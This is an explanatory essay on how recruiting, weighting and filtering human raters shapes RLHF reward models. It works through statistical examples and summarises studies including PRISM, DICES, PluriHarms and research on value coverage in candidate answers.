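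Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. This may distort the final ranking less than quietly asking a chatbot, because a chatbot's choices can consistently favour one kind of reply. The pooled rate for the gentle reply is 0.62. If 10% of the choices were random, the rate would fall to 0.608 and the score gap would shrink from 0.49 to 0.44. Random choices weaken the public's preference without reversing it, and deliberate sabotage by a tenth of raters wouldn't reverse it either. But if 20% of the ratings came from a chatbot that always picked the brisk reply, the rate would fall to 0.8 × 0.62 = 0.496, and the reward model would favour the brisk reply.

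### What a rating is for

Whether these raters are the wrong people depends on what the developer wants from them. A contractor who follows a guide to "excellent" replies is filling the role Coyne calls extension, and a company has no reason to make contractors in that role representative of the public. Coyne's other two roles, evidence and authority, call for different people. Raters may provide evidence about a fact or about public opinion, and each requires a different kind of sample.

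| Purpose of the rating | Whom to recruit | What a split between raters means |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the developer's wishes | People who choose as the developer would | Somebody misread the guidelines |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Somebody is mistaken, or the case is hard |
| Give evidence about public opinion | A representative sample of the public | Opinion is divided, in roughly that proportion |
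| Have a say in the decision | A random, representative sample of the public | A dispute that needs a fair voting rule |

The panicking presenter could come under any of these. A developer who asks which reply fits the company's style guide needs raters who know the guide. A developer who asks which reply is more likely to get a nervous speaker through the talk needs speaking coaches and people who have had stage fright, even though most of the public may not have had it. Coyne draws here on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a given situation often notice harms that outsiders miss. For questions of this kind, the sample should cover a wide range of relevant experience and need not match the makeup of the public.

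More raters also help with factual questions, provided they judge independently and each is right more than half the time. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each rater is right 60% of the time, the majority vote of 11 raters is right about 75% of the time, and that of 101 raters about 98%. If each is right only 40% of the time, adding raters makes the majority vote less accurate. Raters' judgments may not be independent if they discuss hard cases in a shared channel or consult the same chatbot.

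Giving raters authority requires the most from a developer. Coyne argues that a lone contractor has no special right to decide how an assistant speaks to everyone else, but that a randomly drawn, representative group might, like a small legislature. The developer must also agree to let the group's decisions count even when it dislikes them. One objection is that raters work for the company and so can't have authority over it. Coyne answers that governments regularly set up agencies and then don't interfere with them. The analogy is fair, but it shows how far ordinary rating work is from the ideal, since an independent agency is not much use if the government can dismiss its members for disagreeing.

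Screening raters for agreement with the researchers can make a representative sample unrepresentative. Suppose a developer recruits a representative group, then keeps only raters who agree with the researchers on at least 75% of test queries, and suppose the researchers always prefer gentle replies. Everyone agrees with the researchers 90% of the time on ordinary queries. On contested queries like the presenter's, members of group 1 still agree 90% of the time, but members of group 2 agree only 20% of the time. If 10% of the test is contested, group 2 averages 83% and passes. If 30% is contested, it averages 69% and fails, so the sample no longer represents both sides of the question that divides the groups. Coyne calls this kind of conflict self-defeat. A developer who wants only to catch careless raters could show each person the same query twice and check whether their answers match.

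Coyne also warns about companies that present ratings as the public's view while keeping control of the result, which shifts responsibility onto raters who had no power over it. He proposes dividing the work. In one pipeline, experts could judge factual accuracy and a public sample could judge tone, while the company openly takes responsibility for its own rules.

### Quotas and strata

For the last two rows of the table, a developer has to specify which public to sample. ChatGPT's users, the adults of one country and the people affected by ChatGPT's answers are different populations. Even "users" is ambiguous, because someone who sends a hundred prompts a day could count once or a hundred times.

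The textbook method is to draw people at random from a complete list. Stratified sampling first divides the list into groups and draws at random within each, so that no group is underrepresented by chance. This makes the estimate much more precise when the groups disagree. In a population that is 60% group 1 and 40% group 2, with their 90% and 20% chances of picking the gentle reply, a simple random sample of 1,000 people estimates the pooled rate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Drawing exactly 600 people from group 1 and 400 from group 2 cuts the error to 1.1 points. A simple random sample would need about 2,000 people to match that.

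Rating projects rarely have a list of the population to sample from, so they use quotas. The recruiter sets a target for each group, say 400 people over 50, and accepts volunteers until the places are full. The resulting age breakdown can look identical to that of a stratified sample, but the 400 are whichever over-50s saw the advertisement and wanted the work. Two research datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, recruited some of their raters to match national populations, which is still uncommon in this field.

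Matching several traits at once quickly gets difficult. Two sexes, five age bands, five levels of education and four regions make 200 combinations, so a sample of 1,000 has an average of five raters for each. Many combinations will be empty. Survey researchers usually settle for matching the total for each trait separately, which is called raking. The sample then has the right numbers of young people and graduates, but may have too many young graduates.

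Proportional samples also give imprecise estimates for small groups. A group that makes up 5% of the population gets 50 of 1,000 places, so if its members are evenly split on a question, the estimate of their preferences has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A developer who needs to know what that group thinks can recruit 300 of its members instead, which reduces the standard error to about 3 points, and then give each of them less weight when estimating the population's average.

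### Weighting, and what it cannot repair

Weighting corrects the proportions after recruitment. Each rater gets a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, and training multiplies the loss on each of that rater's comparisons by the weight.

Suppose group 2 makes up 40% of the population but only 100 of 1,000 raters. Each of its members gets a weight of 0.40 / 0.10 = 4, and each of the other 900 raters gets 0.60 / 0.90 ≈ 0.67. If every rater judges the presenter's replies once, the unweighted rate for the gentle reply is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, which gives a score gap of 1.59. With weights, the rate is 0.62 and the gap is 0.49, the same as in a sample with the right proportions.

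The correction has a cost, because 100 people now stand in for 400. A standard formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, expresses it as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted raters who would give about the same precision:

effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The weights sum to 100 × 4 + 900 × 0.67 = 1,000, and their squares sum to 100 × 16 + 900 × 0.44 = 2,000. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 2,000 = 500, half the actual size. This is a rule of thumb, and the true loss depends on how much opinion varies within each group. Recruiting 400 members of group 2 at the start would have avoided this loss.

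Even careful weighting can't correct some faults in a sample. The most obvious is that if nobody from a group is in the sample, there is no one to weight up. Suppose a quarter of the population never uses the platform where the developer recruits, and everyone else prefers one of two replies at a pooled rate of 0.62. The rate for the whole population could then be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.72, depending on what the missing quarter think, so a majority could prefer either reply. Recruiting another 10,000 people from the same platform wouldn't narrow that range.

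Weighting also assumes that the members of each group who took part resemble those who did not. Suppose members of group 2 who do online rating work are more used to chatty software than the rest of their group, and pick the gentle reply 50% of the time instead of 20%. The weighted rate is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, which is 12 points too high even though the weighted demographics match the population. It's hard to see how a developer would notice this from the ratings alone.

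The choice of traits matters for the same reason. Age and sex are easy to record, but if the preference for gentle or brisk replies varies with religion or temperament, matching on age and sex may help very little. Weighting also cannot turn a judgement made under a company's guidelines into the rater's own opinion.

### Many choices from few people

Raters usually judge far more than one query each, which makes a dataset look bigger than it is. Someone who likes brevity will tend to choose the shorter reply again and again, so their hundredth choice adds less about the public than a stranger's first. Statisticians call this clustering. They measure it by the within-rater correlation ρ, which is 0 if two choices by the same person are no more alike than choices by two different people and 1 if they are always alike. When each of the raters makes m choices,

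effective number of comparisons = actual number / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ).

If ρ is a modest 0.05 and 40 raters supply 10,000 comparisons, each makes 250, the divisor is 1 + 249 × 0.05 = 13.45, and the 10,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 740 independent ones. If 1,000 raters make ten each, the divisor is 1.45 and the total is equivalent to about 6,900. Even with 100,000 comparisons, the 40 raters would supply the equivalent of only about 790 independent ones, and however many they made, the equivalent could never exceed 40 / 0.05 = 800.

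The figure of 0.05 is an assumption, and the true value depends on the queries. When the right answer is fairly obvious, ρ should be close to zero, and 40 raters may be plenty. When every query asks raters to choose between a gentle reply and a brisk one, the two-group population has a ρ of about 0.5, and the 10,000 comparisons from 40 raters carry only as much information as about 80 independent ones. Using a small team therefore does the most harm on questions where people differ, which are the ones that raise the problem of whose preferences count. The formula also applies to estimating a single average, whereas a reward model learns thousands of things at once, so these numbers are only a guide to scale.

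Recruiting many raters helps little if a few of them make most of the comparisons. Suppose 1,000 people take part, but 20 of them supply 8,000 of the 10,000 comparisons. At ρ = 0.05, the full set carries as much information as about 590 independent comparisons, less than 40 raters would provide by sharing the work equally. Capping each person's contribution would help. OpenAI capped InstructGPT's prompts this way, taking at most 200 from any customer.

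Raters who secretly use the same chatbot form a hidden cluster of this kind. If 100 of the 1,000 equal contributors use it, it is as if one rater had made all 1,000 of their comparisons. The effective number of comparisons then drops from 6,900 to about 1,600, even if the chatbot is no more consistent than a person.

Comparisons from the same ranking are also not independent. Ouyang and colleagues got 36 pairs from each ranking of nine answers, but the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking already determine the other 28. When they shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate judgements, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. Putting all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step prevented this, but the data still came from the same 40 raters.

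A developer with a fixed budget can work out how to divide it. The best number of comparisons per rater is about

√((cost of recruiting a rater / cost of a comparison) × (1 − ρ) / ρ).

Suppose that recruiting and training a rater costs $100 and each comparison costs $5. At ρ = 0.05, the formula gives about 20 comparisons per rater. The 40 raters with 250 comparisons each would cost $54,000. The same money would pay for 270 raters with 20 comparisons each, and their 5,400 comparisons would be worth about 2,770 independent ones, nearly four times as many as the 40 raters provide. However, the developer would have only about half as many comparisons in total, and so could cover fewer kinds of prompt.

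## How much does the result change when the raters change?

The presenter example uses invented figures, with 90% of one group and 20% of the other picking the gentle reply. If real groups differed that much, almost any mistake in recruiting raters would noticeably change the reward model. Several experiments have changed the raters and measured the effect.

### PRISM and its raters

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and recorded 8,011 of their conversations with 21 language models. An ID links each rating to the person's answers in a survey about their background and values. All participants came from the crowdwork site Prolific, spoke English and earned £9 an hour. In the UK and the US, the team matched samples of at least 300 people to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, although some skew remained.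 Elsewhere it ran 33 national studies, balanced by gender where possible. The whole sample still leans white, Western and educated.

The team asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the rating as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant didn't see. The team gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so they rated by their own opinions, unlike the contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies.

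PRISM is useful for showing how much the choice of best assistant depends on which people are asked. It doesn't show which assistant people would like best today, because its conversations took place between 22 November and 22 December 2023 and the models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, which have all since been replaced.

### What different people ask, and which model they prefer

When raters write their own prompts, recruiting different people also changes the prompts. In one of Kirk and colleagues' three case studies on the data, software sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics, and the team tested whether participants' gender, age, ethnicity, religion or region of birth predicted which topics they raised. About 11% of the links tested were statistically significant, at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Older participants talked more about elections and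 travel than younger ones did, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

The topics still overlapped a lot. In one cluster of nearly identical messages, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Even participants who asked the same thing preferred different answers, so differences in topic can't explain all of the disagreement.

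For another case study, the team ranked the 21 models by how often each one's answers beat the others', using only the 6,669 conversations of participants who had completed equal numbers of each type of conversation. The rankings varied so much between random samples of 100 participants that the top ten models were hard to separate. Restricting the ranking to one region also moved some models a long way. PaLM 2 dropped four places among US participants, a small Llama model dropped seven in Asia, and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model rose seven in Africa. Some of these moves may be due to chance, given how noisy the rankings are with only 100 people.

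### Who chooses, and who is satisfied

In the remaining case study, which comes closest to a developer's problem, Kirk and colleagues simulated a small panel that picks one model for everybody by choosing the one it rates highest on average. They drew panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the representative sample, and panels of 100 containing only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over. They then measured how satisfied four populations would be with each panel's choice: everyone, people who were not men, people who were not white, and people under 45. The two measures of satisfaction were the chosen model's average rating and how often people rated it highest among the models that answered their opening message. They repeated the simulation for the UK and the US.

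Small panels were more likely to pick a model that people liked less on average. Panels drawn from a single group tended to leave people outside that group less satisfied. In the US data, for example, panels of 100 men made worse choices for the whole population than representative panels of the same size.

All-white panels in the US chose models that satisfied the whole population better on average than those chosen by representative panels, but that left non-white people worse off. Kirk and colleagues don't explain this, but an invented example shows how it could happen. Suppose 75% of people rate model X four points above model Y on average, and the other 25% rate Y four points above X. The population then prefers X by an average of two points. If the differences between each person's two ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points within each group, a representative panel of 100 picks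 X about 79% of the time. A panel of 100 drawn only from the majority picks X about 95% of the time, because leaving out the group that prefers Y raises X's expected advantage to four points.

Better sampling can't remove the conflict between people's preferences. In the US sample, even the model that did best on the choice measure came first only 45% of the time against three randomly chosen models, compared with 25% expected by chance. Most people would therefore have preferred a different model, whichever one the panel chose.

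The simulation probably makes large panels look slightly better than they are, because the panel members also belonged to the population whose satisfaction the team measured. It also only chooses among finished models, so a developer who wants to know how raters affect training has to train on different people's labels and compare the results.

### Training on one group's labels

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each participant rated five answers to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. A model without safety training wrote the answers, so that the set would include many objectionable ones. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and their scores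 differed in 85% of cases.

Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, conservatives rated them over a quarter higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than white participants. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they are most likely differences in the odds of giving a higher rating. The scores themselves may differ by much less.

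Ali and colleagues then used DPO to tune seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on equal numbers of labels from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' answers. The table shows the average differences across the seven models. It also includes two experiments in which the team kept the same raters but changed how it used their ratings.

| Change to the training data | Effect on the tuned models' scores |
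|---|---|
| Women's labels instead of men's | Toxicity 0.035 lower |
| Liberals' labels instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher |
| White raters' labels instead of Black raters' | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher |
| A five-point scale instead of two options | Toxicity 0.044 lower |
| Every rating kept instead of a majority vote | Toxicity 0.084 lower |

For comparison, tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, and tuning on everyone's emotional awareness ratings raised that score by 0.083. Switching from men's to women's labels therefore had about a seventh of the effect that tuning had on toxicity. The differences between political groups and between ethnic groups were each more than half as large as the effect of tuning on emotional awareness, mainly because that effect was so small.

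These results show that a group's labels measurably affect a tuned model. They don't show that white or liberal raters produce more emotionally aware models, because GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for emotional awareness. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but the Black and conservative participants may have judged emotional awareness differently. Ali and colleagues would have needed people from each group to rate the new answers to find out whether the tuned models suited the groups whose labels they were trained on. The prompts were also all about gender, so the differences could well be smaller on requests for recipes or code.

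The advantage of keeping every rating may also be confounded by the amount of data, since a majority vote leaves far fewer labels to train on. But that probably isn't the whole explanation, because averaging the ratings also leaves only one label per answer and still lowered toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping them all. Requiring full agreement lowered it by only 0.039, but that rule would have thrown out about 85% of the answers. A developer who recruits a varied sample and then keeps only the unanimous answers loses much of the benefit of recruiting it.

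### Testing one reward model on different groups

Researchers can also keep the reward model fixed and change whose choices it has to predict. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared nine existing reward models with the choices of PRISM participants, grouped by traits such as location and religion. Across the nine models, the gap in agreement between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups was 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points for gender, 2.7 to 8.1 for location and 7.8 to 16.1 for religion. According to Li and colleagues, Ryan and colleagues reported in 2024 that preference tuning also changed language models' performance by different amounts for users in different places.

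The gaps between religions may overstate the real differences, because a maximum minus a minimum tends to grow with the number of groups and with the noise in the smallest ones. For one of the nine models, a gap of 10.1 points between religions had a p-value of 0.22, so it could easily be chance. The gaps between locations are smaller but have much stronger statistical support, with eight of the nine significant. They still can't be attributed to taste alone, because participants rated answers to their own prompts, and a reward model might do worse for one region because people there raised harder topics.

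### How much of the disagreement is demographic

A group difference can be real and still explain little of why individuals disagree. To measure how much it explains, researchers need many people to judge the same material. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans each judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They later removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 judgements of every conversation.

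*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), an analysis of the DICES ratings, describes a conversation in which a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees to wait. Seventy percent of the 23 Black raters called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that Black raters' answers reflect generations of racist violence.

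This is a large gap, but it leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. If we count "unsafe" as 1 and any other answer as 0, the variance between the two groups' averages is 0.028 and the total variance among these 48 people is 0.250, so race accounts for about 11% of the variance. The same calculation gives 50% for the two groups in the presenter example. Guessing each rater's answer from race alone would be right for 32 of the 48 people, or 67%, compared with 52% for guessing "unsafe" for everyone. Homan and colleagues picked this conversation to illustrate a split, so race probably explains less in a typical one.

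Ali and colleagues also found that labels varied a great deal within groups. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For toxicity, α was 0.38 among women and the same among men, so raters of the same sex disagreed 62% as much as chance would predict. Within the political and ethnic groups, α ranged from 0.33 to 0.44.

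Other researchers have tried to predict individual ratings. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), adding raters' demographics to a model reduced its prediction error by 10%, and adding their survey answers instead reduced it by about as much. Using both reduced the error by 22%. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes an earlier system that predicted ratings better than models using only the text, but demographics did not improve its predictions. Demographics evidently help in some datasets but not others, and most of the error remains even where they help.

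Combinations of traits can also matter. Homan and colleagues found strong joint effects of ethnicity and gender, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. A sample that matches the population on ethnicity and on gender separately could still have too few of these women. The study's findings about Indigenous raters are based on only ten people, so they need confirming in a larger sample.

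### What quotas can still do

Even when demographics explain only a tenth of the variance, quotas are useful, mainly because they protect against a lopsided sample. An all-white panel would probably not have voted the lynching conversation unsafe, while an all-Black panel probably would have. A quota prevents either result from arising just because of where the developer advertised for raters.

Quotas add little precision here, though. If a population had the same mix and opinions as those 48 raters, fixing the numbers of Black and white people in a sample of 1,000 would reduce the standard error from 1.58 to 1.49 percentage points. Recruiting about 130 more people at random would do the same. In the presenter example, where the groups disagreed far more, quotas improved precision as much as recruiting another 1,000 people would have.

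One rater also cannot represent a whole demographic group. A developer who added a single Black rater to a panel would have had a 30% chance of getting someone who did not call this conversation unsafe. Similarly, personalising an assistant by demographic group would often give people the answer that others in their group prefer rather than the one they prefer themselves. Quotas based on relevant experience or attitudes may work better, as the gains from survey answers in *When the Majority is Wrong* suggest, but the developer has to know which attitudes matter before recruiting.

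A rater's job can matter as much as their background. Each of the 350 conversations that the Americans judged also has a label from one of Google's in-house safety experts, who define the guidelines. The expert disagreed with the crowd's majority in 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse. Replacing the experts with the public would therefore have made this dataset considerably more permissive, even with a perfect sample of the public.

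### When the same person gives two answers

So far, I have treated each label as the rater's real opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question this. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. These people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Others have relevant values but form a view only when asked, so their answer depends on what the wording brings to mind.

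Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 136 of the 683 pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant rated a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time.

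The team classified 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the exchange was identical. It judged that 57% showed no real preference, as with the greeting, and 32% showed a preference made up on the spot, as with the Kanye West answer. Because the researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, the percentages don't apply to PRISM as a whole.

The slider may also exaggerate the problem. PRISM participants saw up to four opening answers together, so a plain greeting could score 100 next to three refusals but 50 next to three livelier greetings. Comparing answers removes some of this variation, because a rater's generous mood raises both scores equally. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes easier than judging an abstract quality, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

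Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. The team found three pairs of prompts that it considered to mean the same thing. In 17% of cases, the same rater scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request with different technical phrasing. Because there were only three pairs, the 17% figure could change a lot with different prompts.

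### Filtering for consistency

Removing inconsistent raters shifted the result in one direction, toward judging prompts more harmful. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and a rater's inconsistency correlated with their average harm rating at −0.65. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

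The filter makes sense if the raters it removes were moving the slider at random. Random ratings average about 50, so if careful raters average 70, the random raters look permissive, and removing them brings the average closer to what people really think.

But the scale itself could produce the same pattern among equally careful raters. Suppose two raters each vary by 20 points up or down when they judge equivalent prompts. One centres on 55 and gives 35 and 75, which are 40 points apart. The other centres on 95 and would give 75 and 115, but the scale stops at 100, so the scores are 25 points apart. A filter that allows a difference of up to 30 removes the moderate rater and keeps the strict one.

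A filter like this can reverse a majority even if no rater changes their mind. Suppose 55 of 100 raters think a prompt is acceptable and 45 think it harmful. If the filter removes 22 of the permissive raters and 5 of the strict ones, the majority now rates the prompt harmful, by 40 votes to 33. The new verdict is probably an improvement if the 22 were answering at random, but if they were moderates with real opinions, the developer has denied them a say.

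Checking the demographics afterwards may not reveal this. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency. A sample could therefore match the census both before and after filtering, even if filtering changed its average opinion a lot.

In other cases, quality checks change who is in the sample. Aroyo and colleagues started with 61 men and 62 women for the 350 DICES conversations. Their checks for suspiciously fast work and for raters who gave every conversation the same label removed 14 of the men and 5 of the women. They removed 6 of the 29 Black raters but no Latino or Latina raters. The removals may all have been justified, but they raised the share of women from about half to 55%. Homan and colleagues also flagged raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, but inspected those raters'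 answers before removing anyone. Without that inspection, a minority with a consistent view would look like bad workers.

Asking raters to make the same comparison twice is a safer check, because the result doesn't depend on how strict a rater is. The developer can then compare the results with and without the raters who fail this check. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

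### When working conditions change the answer

Raters' preferences may also shift in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who spend long periods reading distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. After a morning of messages about abuse and self-harm, a rater who would normally pick the brisk reply to the presenter might pick the gentle one. If all of a contractor's raters read similar messages, their shifts won't cancel out, and hiring a more representative group to work under the same conditions wouldn't help.

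Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show how tuning could amplify a modest effect. If 20% of comparisons come from raters in this state, and those comparisons are 15 percentage points more likely to favour the comforting answer, the pooled rate rises by 0.20 × 0.15 = 3 points. Starting from an even split, that adds 0.12 to the score gap. Idealised tuning then multiplies the odds of producing the comforting answer over the other by e^(0.12/β), where β is the penalty for drifting from the original model. With β at 0.1, the odds more than triple. The same formula applies to any 3-point change in an even pooled rate, including one caused by recruiting different people, so small differences between samples can have larger effects after tuning than the ratings suggest. Real training stops short of this ideal, and a larger β weakens the effect.

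The 20% and the 15 points are illustrations, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no direct evidence that preference raters change in this way. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderators, who do related work but don't usually choose between chatbot replies. A developer could test the idea by randomly assigning raters to judge the presenter's two replies before or after a batch of distressing prompts. If raters who judged them afterwards picked the gentle reply more often, working through the distressing prompts would have caused the difference.

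## How do prompts and candidate answers limit what raters can express?

Even raters who perfectly represent the public can choose only between the answers they are shown, so a reward model can learn a preference only if some query tests it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on the user's faith, and others would prefer a secular one about giving healing time. If every candidate answer is secular, both kinds of rater pick the secular reply they like best, and the reward model can't learn from their choices that some of them wanted a religious one.

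The Bradley–Terry formula makes this exact. Suppose a reply's score is b + w · f, where f is 1 for a religious reply and 0 for a secular one, w is the value that raters place on religious content, and b covers everything else. The gap between two replies is then

(b_A − b_B) + w · (f_A − f_B).

When both replies are secular, the second term is zero whatever w is, so every value of w fits the choices equally well. Recruiting more raters doesn't help. If only 100 of 10,000 queries compare a religious reply with a secular one, the estimate of w depends on those 100. If none do, w depends only on the base model and the comparisons on other subjects.

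### What 15,000 people chose

Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tested whether language models' usual answers cover what people want. They used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority, national pride) to secular-rational values (reason, individual autonomy, openness to social change). The other runs from survival values (putting economic and physical security first) to self-expression values (such as tolerance, environmental protection and a say in decisions).

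The team wrote 60 prompts for everyday uses of a chatbot, including one about overcoming stage fright. For each, they had Meta's Llama-3.3-70B write short answers from different points of view, then picked three by hand, one from each end of a value scale and one balanced. The fourth was the model's ordinary answer. About 70% of the prompts used one of the two Inglehart–Welzel scales, and the others used individualism or gender roles.

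The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It matched each sample to the national population on age, gender, education, region and, in the US, race. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and picked a favourite answer to each. A secular-rational or self-expression choice counted as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice as 0. A person's position on each scale was the average of their scores on it.

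In every country, people clustered around the middle of both scales, but many were well to either side. The distributions were similar across the five countries, even though the same scales separate countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the survey covers topics like God and abortion, while their prompts were requests for things like travel tips and wedding toasts. For everyday prompts like these, recruiting raters from more countries might add little disagreement, because most of it already exists within each country.

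The team then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and used GPT-4o to judge which side of the balanced answer each reply fell on. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational side of one scale and the self-expression side of the other. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both scales.

### What the 41% means

Participants weren't shown the answers of all 21 models, so this figure doesn't mean that 59% of people disliked them. They did see Llama's ordinary answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with 25% for random choice. The main analysis excludes these choices because the ordinary answer usually leaned towards self-expression, which gave people two options on that side. Including them moved people's scores towards self-expression, although many stayed on the survival side and the traditional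 scale stayed balanced.

Leaving those choices out also makes each person's score noisy. About 14 of an American's 20 prompts concerned the two scales, and dropping 61% of the choices leaves five or six, or roughly three per scale. If people had no relevant values and picked among the three remaining answers at random, three choices per scale would put 63% of them at or above the midpoint on a given scale, and 40% on both. If the lowest model scores were near the midpoint, random picking would have produced almost the same result as the headline figure of 41%. That figure alone is weak evidence that people hold stable and different values, though ratings the team collected later do support that conclusion.

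The judge, GPT-4o, also adds some error. On the hand-labelled English answers, it agreed with the researchers 80% of the time on the traditional scale and 89% on the survival scale. That seems accurate enough to show the direction of the models' bias, but not to rank one model against another.

### Why more randomness doesn't produce more variety

Developers usually get candidate answers by running a model several times at a high temperature, which makes its choice of each next word more random. This varies the wording more than the values. Given the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o began all four of its answers with "Of course!" and then asked what was on the user's mind. Across the 60 prompts and 21 models, only 15% of four-answer sets included an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. Zhang and colleagues found that raising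 the temperature did not steadily improve coverage of values.

If every prompt had the same chance of drawing a traditional answer, 15% coverage would mean that about 4% of individual answers were traditional, since 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15. Reaching 60% coverage by the same method would take about 23 answers per prompt, far more than a rater can sensibly compare.

Researchers still dispute whether language models are unusually uniform in general. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended prompts from real users. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that the earlier paper's baseline was answers to unrelated prompts, which would differ anyway, and that it collected no answers from people for comparison, but leaves open whether the effect is real. The problem for reward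 models remains either way, because even if people would write equally similar replies to the grieving user, raters can't express a view on faith unless the replies differ on it.

### Asking for all the answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It needs only one model and a change of instructions:

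1. The developer gives the model the user's prompt and asks it for four answers that represent diverse values, with a marker at the start of each.
2. The model writes all four in a single output. By the time it writes the second, the first is part of the text it is continuing, so it can take a different line.
3. Software splits the output at the markers, and the rater sees four separate answers.

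The instruction doesn't mention religion, security or any other specific value, but coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%. For the user who was procrastinating, one of GPT-4o's answers now suggested that the user might need a break, another offered to talk through the task, a third urged five minutes of work, and a fourth praised slowing down.

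Coverage matters only if it changes what a model learns, so the team ran a training experiment on PRISM's opening prompts, with 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. It compared PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, with negatively correlated answers from one Llama model. In place of human raters, a GPT-4o judge always chose the answer closest to a target value, such as traditional. The team then trained two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, by four methods:

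- **Prompt steering** puts ten chosen answers into the model's instructions as examples and leaves its weights alone.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to imitate the chosen answers.
- **DPO** trains it on chosen and rejected answers together.
- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning method, here with the judge supplying the reward.

The table shows how often the judge found the trained model's answers closer to the target value than the untrained model's, averaged over the two sizes. A score of 50% means no change. In each cell, the figure before the arrow is for PRISM's original answers and the figure after it is for negatively correlated answers.

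| Method | Traditional | Survival | Secular-rational | Self-expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 51% → 56% | 51% → 48% | 50% → 55% | 55% → 82% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55% → 70% | 61% → 76% | 50% → 56% | 53% → 74% |
| DPO | 55% → 81% | 61% → 83% | 52% → 67% | 62% → 91% |
| GRPO | 59% → 81% | 64% → 84% | 50% → 60% | 52% → 76% |

Secular-rational and self-expression values improved as well, although the models already leaned that way. This fits the formula for w, because a rater's choice among four secular answers doesn't show whether the rater prefers secular or religious replies.

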